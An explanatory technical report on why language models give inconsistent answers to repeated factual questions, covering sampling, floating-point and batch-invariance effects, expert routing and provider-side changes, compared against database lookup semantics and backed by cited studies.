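# Why language models give different answers to the same factual question, and what a stable lookup would require

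## What would it mean for a language model to look up a fact?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. People ask chatbots built on these models, like ChatGPT and Claude, questions they might otherwise look up in an encyclopedia, such as a person's birthplace or the year a company started. The answer can change when the same question is asked again or worded differently. A database rarely does this, because it finds a stored record and returns what the record contains. To say how far a language model differs from a database, we first need a definition of a lookup that other kinds of systems could also meet.

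A structured database, or knowledge base, stores the birthplace of the mathematician Alan Turing as a triple of subject, predicate and object: (Alan Turing, born in, London). A query supplies the subject and predicate, and the database returns the object. A language model instead takes text and assigns probabilities to possible continuations. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3, given the words "Alan Turing was born in", assigned a probability of 83% to "London" and the remaining 17% to other continuations. GPT-3's weights made "London" much more probable than the rest, but the model had no record that a curator could open to check whether the fact was there.

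### How a model arrives at an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the prompt, which is all the text the model receives, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a likely first token, and once it is part of the text, "Darwin" becomes the likely second. A different first token would also affect the rest of the answer.

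Temperature controls how random the pick is. The software divides every logit u by the temperature τ before applying softmax:

probability of token i = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy case, the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary of only four tokens:

| Next token | Logit | Probability at τ = 1 | at τ = 0.5 | at τ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
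| all | 1.2 | .44 | .59 | .95 |
| the | 0.9 | .33 | .32 | .05 |
| your | 0.1 | .15 | .07 | 0 |
| that | −0.5 | .08 | .02 | 0 |

Running this prompt a hundred times at temperature 1 would produce "all" about 44 times and another token the rest of the time, even with everything working correctly. Greedy decoding replaces the random draw by always choosing the most probable token. A temperature setting of zero is meant to select greedy decoding, because sampling divides by the temperature and division by zero is undefined.

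Jurafsky and Martin point out that greedy decoding produces exactly the same string every time if the context and the model's probabilities are identical. But Anthropic warns developers in its documentation that even at temperature 0.0 the results "will not be fully deterministic". Developers also can't always set the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, any temperature a developer sends to that model has no effect.

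GPT-3 had no search tool and no document about Turing in its prompt, so "London" came from its weights, the numbers set during training. What a model can recall from its weights is its parametric memory. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) defines two other sources a model can use. Context-window information is in the current prompt or conversation and guides the output without changing the weights. External memory is a separate store, such as a database, that people can edit. According to *Attention Is Not Retention* (Zahn, Beton and Chana, 2026), weights have vast capacity but offer no native way to overwrite or delete a single fact.

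### Where the comparison with databases came from

The idea of treating a language model as a knowledge base dates from 2019, when *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) tested how many facts the models of the day could supply without further training. Its test, LAMA, turned each fact into a sentence with a blank, using one hand-written template per relation. For birthplaces, the template was "[S] was born in [O]", with the person's name filled in and the place left blank. Each model then ranked about 21,000 candidate tokens for the blank. The paper defined knowing a fact as being able to fill the blank correctly.

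In these older results, the best model Petroni and colleagues tested was Google's BERT-large, which had 340 million parameters. It ranked the right birthplace first for 16.1% of 2,937 facts. Ranking places by how often they occurred as answers in the test data scored 4.6%, and a conventional system that extracted triples from Wikipedia sentences, with generous help in matching names, scored 13.8%. Across 41 relations from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, BERT-large scored 32.3% and the extraction system 33.8%. Scores differed much more between kinds of fact than between those two systems. BERT-large scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", but 24.3% on relations where both subject and object could have several partners. Petroni and colleagues concluded that language models "might become a viable alternative" to knowledge bases extracted from text.

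In one of their examples, BERT-large had to complete "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in", where the right answer is Florence. It gave Rome and Florence the same log probability, −1.8, or about a one in six chance each. Naples was just behind at −1.9. A score that counts only the top-ranked token records a hit or a miss here and doesn't show the near-tie.

Petroni and colleagues also found that some templates worked better than others for some relations, so they treated their scores as a lower bound on the models' factual knowledge. This report calls a fact encoded if it is in the weights and recalled if the model produces it in response to a particular prompt, so a fact can be encoded without being recalled. Petroni and colleagues defended using a single template by correctly pointing out that a knowledge base also accepts only one form of query. If the relation's identifier is "works-For"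 and the user asks for "is-working-for", the database gets nothing right.

### Three ways to ask again

People who report that a model "changed its answer" may have done any of three different things.

Run-to-run stability is how often a model gives the same answer when an identical prompt is repeated under identical settings. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. Three attempts through a chat app cannot establish a rate, but they show that the answer can vary without any change in the question.

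A language model may also give a different answer when a question is reworded. Paraphrase consistency is how often differently worded questions with the same meaning get the same answer. Razniewski and colleagues gave GPT-3 the words "Alan Turing married" and got "Sara Lavington" as the top prediction. "Alan Turing and his wife" produced "Sara Turing", his mother's name. Turing never married. To measure consistency, somebody has to decide which wordings count as equivalent, which is difficult here because "his wife" presupposes a marriage and a neutral question would not.

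The remaining possibility is that the question stayed the same but the text around it changed. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) recounts later experiments in which relevant passages in the prompt significantly raised BERT's scores on LAMA. Surrounding text can also mislead a model. Among the follow-ups to LAMA, *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) lists studies of distractors and of mispriming, which means placing a misleading word before the question. It lists these separately from studies of small changes in wording. Users do not always see the surrounding text. Chat services usually put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's message. Jurafsky and Martin report that one such prompt, for Claude Opus 4, is 1,700 words long. If the operator edits the system prompt between two runs, the model receives different prompts even when the user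 types the same question.

It is easy to vary the wording and the surrounding text together by accident. In one of their tests, Petroni and colleagues tried to measure sensitivity to phrasing by taking up to 100 facts per relation, finding ten Wikipedia sentences that expressed each fact, and masking the answer in every sentence. But a Wikipedia sentence about a birthplace often includes other details, such as a date or an occupation, so the sentences differed in more than phrasing.

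Sampling can also spoil a rewording test. If a program drew Conti's birthplace at random from BERT-large's probabilities, two runs of the same prompt would agree only about one time in ten. An experimenter who tried two wordings once each would then probably see a disagreement and might blame the wording, even if it had no effect. Greedy decoding removes this noise, but it doesn't make two wordings agree, because they are different inputs and each can have its own most probable answer.

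### Five conditions for a lookup

A system has lookup semantics if its answer depends only on the key asked for and the current contents of the store. The key is the identifier by which a memory finds a record, here the pair (Alan Turing, born in). Spelled out, that guarantee comes to five conditions:

1. Repeatability: the same prompt, put to an unchanged store, gets the same answer every time.
2. Phrasing invariance: all wordings that ask for the same fact get the same answer.
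3. Context independence: surrounding text makes no difference unless it changes which fact the question is about.
4. Isolated update: changing one record leaves the others alone.
5. Explicit miss: if the store has no record for the key, the system returns "not found" and does not guess.

In symbols,

answer = S[k(q)]

where q is the prompt, k(q) is the key that the prompt picks out, and S is the store. Repeatability needs both halves of the formula to behave the same way each time. Phrasing invariance and context independence are demands on k, which has to send many different texts to one key. Isolated update and the explicit miss are demands on S.

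In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) built a system that follows the formula almost literally. A small language model extracts a subject and a predicate from the user's question. A hash function, which always converts the same input into the same code, turns the pair into an address. The database returns the record at that address, or a "not found" signal if there is none, and a larger language model phrases the reply. Zahn and Chana say the hash function maps equivalent queries to identical keys, but it can do so only if the small model extracts identical pairs from them. If that model writes "born in" for one wording and "birthplace" for another, the hash function produces two unrelated addresses, which is the "works-For" problem again. A database does not protect against rewording on its own, so phrasing invariance has to come from whatever computes k.

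Context independence needs its exception because questions can depend on the text before them. "Where was he born?" has no key until an earlier sentence identifies the person, so k must take that sentence as input. The condition rules out an unrelated paragraph changing the answer once the key is fixed.

Research on knowledge editing, which tries to change single facts inside a trained model, has similar requirements. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) requires generality, meaning that an edited fact stays accessible when the query is reworded, and locality, meaning that unedited knowledge survives the edit. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines generality more broadly, so that the edit must also carry over to any question whose answer logically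 depends on the changed fact. A plain store does not meet this broader standard. If a curator changes Turing's birthplace to Paris and the store has a separate record for his country of birth, that record still contains the United Kingdom. This is correct behavior under isolated update, and the curator or some rule on top of the store must keep the two records consistent. A lookup therefore guarantees less than many people would want from a system that reasons about facts.

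An explicit miss, such as "not found", means only that the store has no record of a fact, not that no such fact exists. Wikidata can express both. As Razniewski and colleagues note, its statement about Turing's spouse has the object "no value", so a query about his wife finds a record that he had none. Newer language models can sometimes report a miss. When Zahn and Chana had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compress 2,000 facts into a short summary and then asked for 20 of them, it answered 40% correctly, replied that it lacked the information for the other 60%, and got none wrong. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (2023), a survey, says that models will always "guess", even at facts they never learned, which is too strong for these newer models. But Claude generated those refusals the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees a refusal whenever a fact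 is missing. DeepSeek-V3, told to answer only if it knew, still produced three birthdays.

A lookup doesn't have to return the correct answer. If a curator enters Paris as Turing's birthplace, a perfect lookup returns Paris for every wording, on every run, until somebody fixes the record. A model can also be consistently wrong. GPT-3's top completion for the town where Turing died was "Warrington", though he died in Wilmslow, and greedy decoding over unchanged probabilities would repeat the mistake every time. A model that sampled his correct birthplace, "London", with 83% probability would be right about five times in six but would still fail the test of repeatability.

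## Why can the same prompt give different answers?

The simplest cause is sampling, the random draw of each token, which is deliberate and often the default. *Request and Response*, part of Amazon's documentation for running Claude on AWS, lists a default temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, each one token long, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Five runs all agree only if every run draws the first answer or every run draws the second:

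0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.168 + 0.002 = 0.17

Somebody who asks five times will therefore see at least one disagreement about 83% of the time, though the model's probabilities never changed. Two runs agree only 58% of the time. Lowering the temperature quickly increases agreement. At 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.84 and 0.16, and five runs all agree 43% of the time. At 0.1, they all agree 99.9% of the time. Longer answers have more chances to differ because the software draws each token separately.

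The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a number called a seed, so runs with the same seed should draw the same numbers. Yet *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that OpenAI's API, the interface programs use to reach its models, still returned some different completions when the seed was fixed. The differences were sparse and clustered at a few token positions. Slight changes in the probabilities would produce this pattern, because a small change alters which token is chosen only when the random number falls close to the boundary between two tokens.

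In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and recorded the log probabilities for the first token of its reply. These values fluctuated around an average. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but it still picks the top token from these shifting probabilities.

### Why the order of addition matters

Language models do most of their arithmetic in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and records separately where the decimal point goes. One format can then cover both very large and very small numbers, at the price of rounding after every addition. With three significant digits, the grouping of a sum changes its result:

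(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010, because 1008 rounds to 1010

The same thing happens in bfloat16, a 16-bit binary format that many models run in. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0078 apart. If the software adds the two small numbers first, their sum of 0.0043 is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each is less than half the gap and is rounded away, so the total is 1.

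Longer sums have more possible results when the order of addition changes. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. A language model adds up thousands of products to compute one output of one layer.

A program that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors every time. Rounding can therefore make the logits differ between identical requests only if something changes the order of the additions.

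### How server traffic changes the order

A server that runs a language model groups waiting requests into a batch and processes them together. A GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computation, has many cores, and batching keeps them busy. Batches are larger when more people are using the service.

The batch size affects how the software divides the work. Multiplying a layer's inputs by its weights produces many output numbers, each a long sum. With a large batch, there are enough sums for every core to compute whole ones. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum across several cores and add the subtotals at the end. It may also switch to chip instructions that add in a different order. In the toy example, a busy server might compute (1000 + 4) + 4 and a quiet one 1000 + (4 + 4).

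He demonstrated the effect by multiplying a row of numbers by a matrix, first with the row alone and then with it as one of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows don't affect the result. On the GPU, however, the two results differed by as much as 1,669, in sums of 4,096 products that could each be as large as a million. Each version gave the same result every time it was run.

This multiplication lacked batch invariance, the property that a request's numerical result does not depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. The number of other requests affects only the order of addition, and their text does not leak into the answer.

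A server can also change the order of addition by dividing a single prompt differently. Many servers cache the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt so they can reuse them. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, the software handles tokens in blocks of 32, so a fresh prompt of 128 tokens fills four blocks. If 80 of the tokens are already cached and the software handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the old tokens and two for the new ones, so it adds five subtotals instead of four. Repeating a prompt could therefore give slightly different numbers even on a server with no other users.

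A change in traffic does not always change the results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, occasionally gave identical results.

### When a rounding error changes a word

Most of these errors don't change the text, because the top token is usually far more probable than the runner-up. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 2.6 million token choices by three models. The top token's logit exceeded the runner-up's by a median of between 4 and 19, depending on the model, and a lead of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as probable. But in about 1% of the choices, the lead was below 0.1.

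Bfloat16 is coarse compared with leads that small. Near 20, its values are 0.125 apart. Suppose the exact logits of two tokens are 20.06 and 20.07. The halfway point between 20 and 20.125 is 20.0625, so the first logit rounds down to 20 and the second rounds up to 20.125, which widens the lead from 0.01 to 0.125. If a different order of addition changes the second logit from 20.07 to 20.06, both round to 20. The software then has to break the tie by a fixed rule, such as taking the token that comes earlier in the vocabulary, and the result may well be the first token instead of the second.

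A lead of 0.125 makes one token e^0.125, or about 1.13, times as probable as the other. If only two tokens are in contention, their probabilities are 53% and 47%. In one of the divergences that Yuan and colleagues recorded, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, which is also a ratio of 1.13. The other run gave both about 46.6%, and the model wrote "have". Cooper and colleagues found that the median lead was also 0.125 at the point where two bfloat16 runs first differed.

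Some engines keep the final logits at higher precision. Cooper and colleagues found that the published code for Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast system stores the layer that produces the logits in FP32, a 32-bit format. Near 20, FP32 values are only about 0.000002 apart. Using FP32 there avoids the coarse rounding at the last step, but it cannot undo errors from earlier layers if an engine runs those in bfloat16.

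Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at which tokens are exposed. They ran each of their test questions 50 times alongside randomly chosen other questions, using four models and four types of chip. The logits moved by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities moved noticeably only for tokens between about 0.1 and 0.9. Softmax explains this. With two candidate tokens, a small change δ in the gap between their logits changes a token's probability p by roughly

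p(1 − p)δ

If δ is 0.06, the probability of a token at 50% moves by 1.5 percentage points, while that of a token at 99% moves by only 0.06 percentage points. Rounding is therefore fairly unlikely to change a factual answer that is much more probable than the alternatives, such as GPT-3's "London" at 83%. It could decide between Rome and Florence in BERT-large, where the two are nearly tied.

### Random threads or changing batches?

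A popular explanation for variation at temperature zero is based on the timing of GPU threads and leaves out the batch. A GPU runs thousands of threads in parallel, and if each adds its number to a shared total as soon as it finishes (an operation called an atomic add), the order of addition depends on which thread finishes first. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why the API output is inconsistent*, gives a version of this explanation, and Yuan and colleagues also attribute the order to thread scheduling.

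He objects that running a language model rarely involves atomic adds, because programmers have found ways to combine subtotals in a fixed order with little loss of speed. He multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got identical results down to the last bit. The forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into logits, is normally just as repeatable, so the same batch of requests gets exactly the same numbers each time.

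*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* supports him. Its experiments gave bitwise identical results when the chip model, software, number format and division of work between GPUs stayed the same. The only exceptions involved atomic operations, which the paper describes as rare in modern engines. The Chinese company DeepSeek has acted on the same diagnosis. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its engineers wrote their own batch-invariant routines because NVIDIA's standard library for matrix multiplication cannot provide batch invariance.

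A server can therefore produce bitwise identical results every time it runs the same batch, while its users still get different answers to the same prompt. Each answer can depend on the other requests in the batch, which the user cannot see or repeat.

Studies disagree on whether large or small batches cause more variation. Using a single GPU and changing which questions shared the batch, Fu and colleagues found that variation grew as they raised the batch size from 2 to 16. Yuan and colleagues, who compared setups with two and four GPUs, found more variation in smaller batches. Neither experiment isolates the reason for this difference, and both results fit He's account, which requires only that different batches can lead to different orders of addition.

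For commercial services, the evidence is indirect. Chauvin and colleagues saw fluctuations in GPT-4.1 that could come from changing batches, but they note that a service is also likely to send successive requests to different GPUs. Outsiders cannot tell from the answers which of these caused the fluctuations.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab tested the batch explanation on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open model from Alibaba. The lab sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

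All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, 11 May 1918. They first differed at token 103, where the model began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 runs and "New York City" in the other 8. The remaining differences appeared later in the texts.

When He replaced the standard routines with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 texts came out identical. This is the strongest evidence for his diagnosis, because removing the suspected cause also removed the variation.

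Queens is a borough of New York City, so both continuations at the split are true, and the runs never disagreed about where Feynman was born. A program that compared the strings would still count a changed answer. The measured stability also depends on how much text one compares. Two of these runs chosen at random would name the birthplace in the same words about 98% of the time. They would match over the full 1,000 tokens less than 8% of the time, because no single text appeared in more than 7.8% of the runs.

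### Hardware, precision and long answers

Yuan and colleagues measured how much the machinery can matter when batch size is only one of the things that change. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs working together, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated everything in three number formats. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, the results on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition were:

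| Number format | Distance between neighbouring values near 20 | Standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BF16 (bfloat16) | 0.125 | 9.15 percentage points |
| FP16 | 0.016 | 5.74 percentage points |
| FP32 | 0.000002 | 0 |

The paper's abstract describes the first result as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which makes it sound smaller than it was. A standard deviation of 9.15 points across 12 values means the highest and lowest were at least 17 points apart, a difference of at least six problems on a 30-problem test. Response length also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

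On MATH500, a larger set of 500 problems, over 90% of the same model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Yet the standard deviation of its accuracy in BF16 was only about one point, so most of the divergences must have either not changed whether the final answer was correct or cancelled each other out.

The type of GPU matters because the software picks different routines for different chips, and each generation of chip has its own undocumented way of adding numbers inside its matrix units. Cooper and colleagues compared three types of NVIDIA GPU on mathematics and science questions. Depending on the model and the test, 31% to 100% of problems got different text on at least one pair of chips. On a single type of GPU, when only the mix of requests in the batch changed, up to 25% of pairs of runs differed. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities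 tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, and suggested that splitting the work across more GPUs makes the order of addition vary more.

Changing the GPU changes the settings, so these comparisons don't strictly measure run-to-run stability. But users of a commercial service can't choose which GPU handles their request, and to them a switch would look like a different answer to the same prompt.

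Long answers are more exposed because each token is another chance for a near-tie to flip. If the chance of a flip is p per token, and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one flip in an answer of L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^L

Cooper and colleagues used this formula to predict how often texts would differ between GPUs, and their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates. Their figures for BF16 imply that p is very roughly 0.002 or a little more. If p is 0.002, a five-token answer would differ between two types of GPU about 1% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 86% of the time.

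After a flip, the new token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute every later token. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers may then take a different line of argument and reach another conclusion. This fits the results of Yuan and colleagues, who saw larger swings in reasoning models than in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write out long reasoning and had a standard deviation of 1.71 points on AIME in BF16. The models also differ in training, so reasoning length may not explain the whole difference. For a factual question, rounding has fewer chances to change the answer if the prompt asks for the answer alone than if it asks for an explanation first.

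### Do mixture-of-experts models vary more?

Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which some layers contain many sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and uses only the few with the highest scores. The other theory of variation at temperature zero in the post on OpenAI's forum is that GPT-4 might be such a model, and that tokens from different users might compete for the same experts.

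The theory comes from a paragraph in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023). In some mixture-of-experts designs, each expert can take only a limited number of tokens from a group. If the group mixes tokens from several requests, one user's tokens can take places that another user's would have had. The model is then deterministic for the batch but not for the individual request. This would be a much more direct influence than rounding, because other people's text would determine which part of the network handles a token. Designs that never drop tokens have no such competition, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek-V3 drops none when it answers requests.

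Routers can also amplify rounding errors. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on training software, gives an example in which a token goes to experts 2 and 7 in one computation and to experts 2 and 8 in another, because experts 7 and 8 have nearly equal scores and a tiny numerical difference changes which one is selected. The token then passes through a different part of the network, which can change the logits by much more than the original error.

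Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often the same model chooses different experts in two programs. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in one program, then ran the same text through a second program used for training. About 10% of the routers' choices differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The gap between the two programs' probabilities, measured by KL divergence, was more than twice that of a similar model without experts. When the researchers forced the second program to reuse the first program's expert choices, the gap fell by half, almost to the level of the model without experts.

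These numbers come from two different engines, so they are weak evidence about two identical requests to one server, where the numerical differences are likely to be smaller. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) notes that near-ties between experts can also be resolved differently from run to run, but gives no rate. The Qwen model in the Feynman experiment is a mixture of experts, and its 1,000 texts became identical once the arithmetic was batch-invariant. Routing in that model therefore added no randomness of its own, though it may have magnified existing rounding errors.

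### Changes outside the arithmetic

Answers can also change because a company changes the model, which batch-invariant arithmetic would not prevent. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which programs reach particular models, from ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the first token in the reply. They counted a suspected change only when the average shifted far beyond an endpoint's usual fluctuation. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, none of them among OpenAI's 19. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public, where a user might expect more stability.

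The method cannot show whether the change was in the weights, the system prompt, the software or the hardware. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists safety updates, cost savings and new infrastructure among the reasons providers change models, often without notice. To save money, a provider can store the weights with fewer digits, which alters every logit a little.

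Unlike an edit to one database record, an update to a model's weights can change the answers to many unrelated questions at once. A user who doesn't know about the update will see only that the same prompt now gives a different answer.

Hidden instructions are another cause. The standard template for Meta's Llama 3.2 puts the current date into the system prompt. Cooper and colleagues noticed that when their tests ran past midnight and the date changed, up to 37.6% of problems appeared to differ between GPUs that would otherwise have agreed. Because a changed prompt can look like a hardware effect, they fixed the date in all the experiments they reported. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 involving larger changes, in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, answered users under an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and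 one on a bad update.

Some chat services personalise answers by saving notes about a user from earlier conversations and inserting them before the question, so two people who type the same words may be sending the model different text. The text may also differ when one person asks the same question before and after a new note is saved.

A service may also pass the question to a different model. Chauvin and colleagues warn that some providers might switch to lighter models at busy times, or choose a version according to the type of question, but they do not measure how often this happens. If providers do switch models at busy times, heavy traffic could change an answer through the choice of model and, separately, through the order of addition.

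Live search adds web pages to the prompt, and these pages can change from hour to hour because sites publish new material or the search engine ranks them differently. Users sometimes want this variation. If a company appoints a new chief executive on Tuesday, a service that gives the same name on Monday and Wednesday is wrong on at least one of those days.

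## How often does a factual answer change between identical runs?

How often answers change depends on whether a tester compares whole texts, as in the Feynman experiment, or only the answers they contain. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure for each method. Both measures give the share of questions on which all N runs of an identical prompt agree. TARr@N, the total agreement rate for raw responses, requires the N texts to match character for character. TARa@N requires only that the answers match after a program extracts them, so "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as agreeing.

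Suppose a tester asks four questions ten times each:

| Question | Ten responses | Same text? | Same answer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital of France | "Paris" ten times | yes | yes |
| Turing's birthplace | "London" six times, "He was born in London" four times | no | yes |
| Conti's birthplace | "Florence" nine times, "Rome" once | no | no |
| Town where Turing died | "Warrington" ten times | yes | yes |

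Here TARr@10 is 50% and TARa@10 is 75%. "Warrington" is wrong but counts as agreement, because neither measure depends on correctness. Both require all ten runs to agree, so the Conti question fails both, even though two of its runs picked at random would agree 80% of the time. Each extra run is another chance to disagree, so a model's rate over ten runs will usually be lower than its rate over five.

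### Ten runs at temperature zero

Atil's team tested five models that are now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B. The eight tasks were all multiple choice, and included high-school European history, accounting and college mathematics. The researchers ran each task ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed, once with bare questions and once with three or five solved examples in the prompt. With the examples, all ten runs agreed on these shares of the questions:

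| Model | History: same answer | History: same text | Mathematics: same answer | Mathematics: same text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.5% | 70.9% | 89% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 81.2% | 9.1% | 50% | 0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.3% | 22.4% | 25% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82.4% | 7.3% | 22% | 0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 55.2% | 23.6% | 7% | 0% |

Answers changed much less often than their wording. GPT-4o almost never wrote the same text all ten times, but it chose the same answer every time on four out of five history questions. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 Turbo was by far the most consistent model, though it got only 38% of the questions right in its median run. GPT-4o got 69% right and was much less consistent.

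The paper's abstract gives two figures that measure different things. "Up to 15%" is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of ten runs. "Up to 70%" is the difference between the share of questions that at least one of the ten runs got right and the share that all ten got right. Mixtral got 75% of the mathematics questions right at least once and 3% right every time, so it got 72% of the questions right in some runs and wrong in others. A model's overall accuracy can stay fairly steady while this happens, because the questions it newly gets right offset those it newly gets wrong.

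### Why short answers are steadier

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues at IBM Research (2025) also found that a model's answers can vary between runs while its overall score stays steady. They asked 26 open models multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and medicine, repeating each question ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. At temperature 1.0, Llama-3-8B made the same choice at least nine times out of ten on only 11% of the general-knowledge questions, yet its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points across the ten runs.

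At temperature 0.3, small models of up to 8 billion parameters typically answered 50% to 80% of the questions consistently, while three medium-sized models did so for 96% to 99%. Pinhanez and colleagues concluded that inconsistency is mostly a problem of small models, but the 2024 results from Atil and colleagues don't fit this well. Mixtral-8x7B, one of the three medium-sized models, answered 98% of questions consistently in the Pinhanez study even at temperature 1.0. In the Atil study, its answers agreed across runs on 7% of the mathematics questions at temperature zero. The two studies used different questions and criteria, but the length of the answers probably matters too. Pinhanez and colleagues cut most answers off after three tokens, enough for a letter. Atil and colleagues let the models write more, and agreement fell as the responses got longer.

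The token probabilities that Fu and colleagues measured help explain this. About 90% moved by less than 0.01 percentage points, and only about 1% moved by 5 points or more. Rounding noticeably moves only middling probabilities, so a one-word answer to an easy question may contain no tokens that are likely to change, whereas a page of explanation will usually contain many. Numerical variation was about the same in models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, so if small models are less stable, the likely reason is that their probabilities are less concentrated on one answer.

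Obscure facts are less stable for the same reason. Suppose a model answers in one token at temperature 1. If it gives the top answer a probability of 99%, ten runs will all agree about 90% of the time. At 83%, GPT-3's figure for Turing's birthplace, they will all agree about 16% of the time. At 50%, they will almost never all agree. Greedy decoding hides this uncertainty unless the top two answers are nearly tied.

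Open-ended prompts can produce a new text on nearly every run. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) gave GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as a request for gardening advice or a haiku, and repeated each 20 or 30 times. At temperature zero, the number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs averaged 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.09 for Llama. At temperature 0.7, it was 0.99 for both.

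The figure of 0.24 corresponds to about seven distinct texts in 30 runs. It doesn't measure how often the output differed, although Nicholson reads it as meaning about a quarter of the time. Two runs would differ 37% of the time if one text appeared 24 times and six others once each, but nearly 90% of the time if all seven were about equally common. The study compared only words, so a harmless rephrasing counted as much as a changed fact.

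### Repeated questions on models from 2026

Few studies have repeated single-answer factual questions on models released in 2026. In the most informative one, *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) drew 50 answers per question from five commercial models. One of their question sets was SimpleQA, which contains over 4,000 short factual questions that are hard for language models. They used GPT-5.4 to group the answers to each question by meaning, then recorded the share of answers in the largest group.

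To compare these shares with accuracy, they sorted the questions into ten bins by share and measured the gap between average share and accuracy in each bin. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, with more weight given to bins with more questions. The average share over all questions cannot exceed the accuracy plus this error, which gives an upper limit on that average for four of the models below. For Claude, the paper gives the average itself.

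| Model, on SimpleQA | Accuracy of the most common answer | Calibration error | Average share of the most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.18 | at most about 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.35 | 83.5% |
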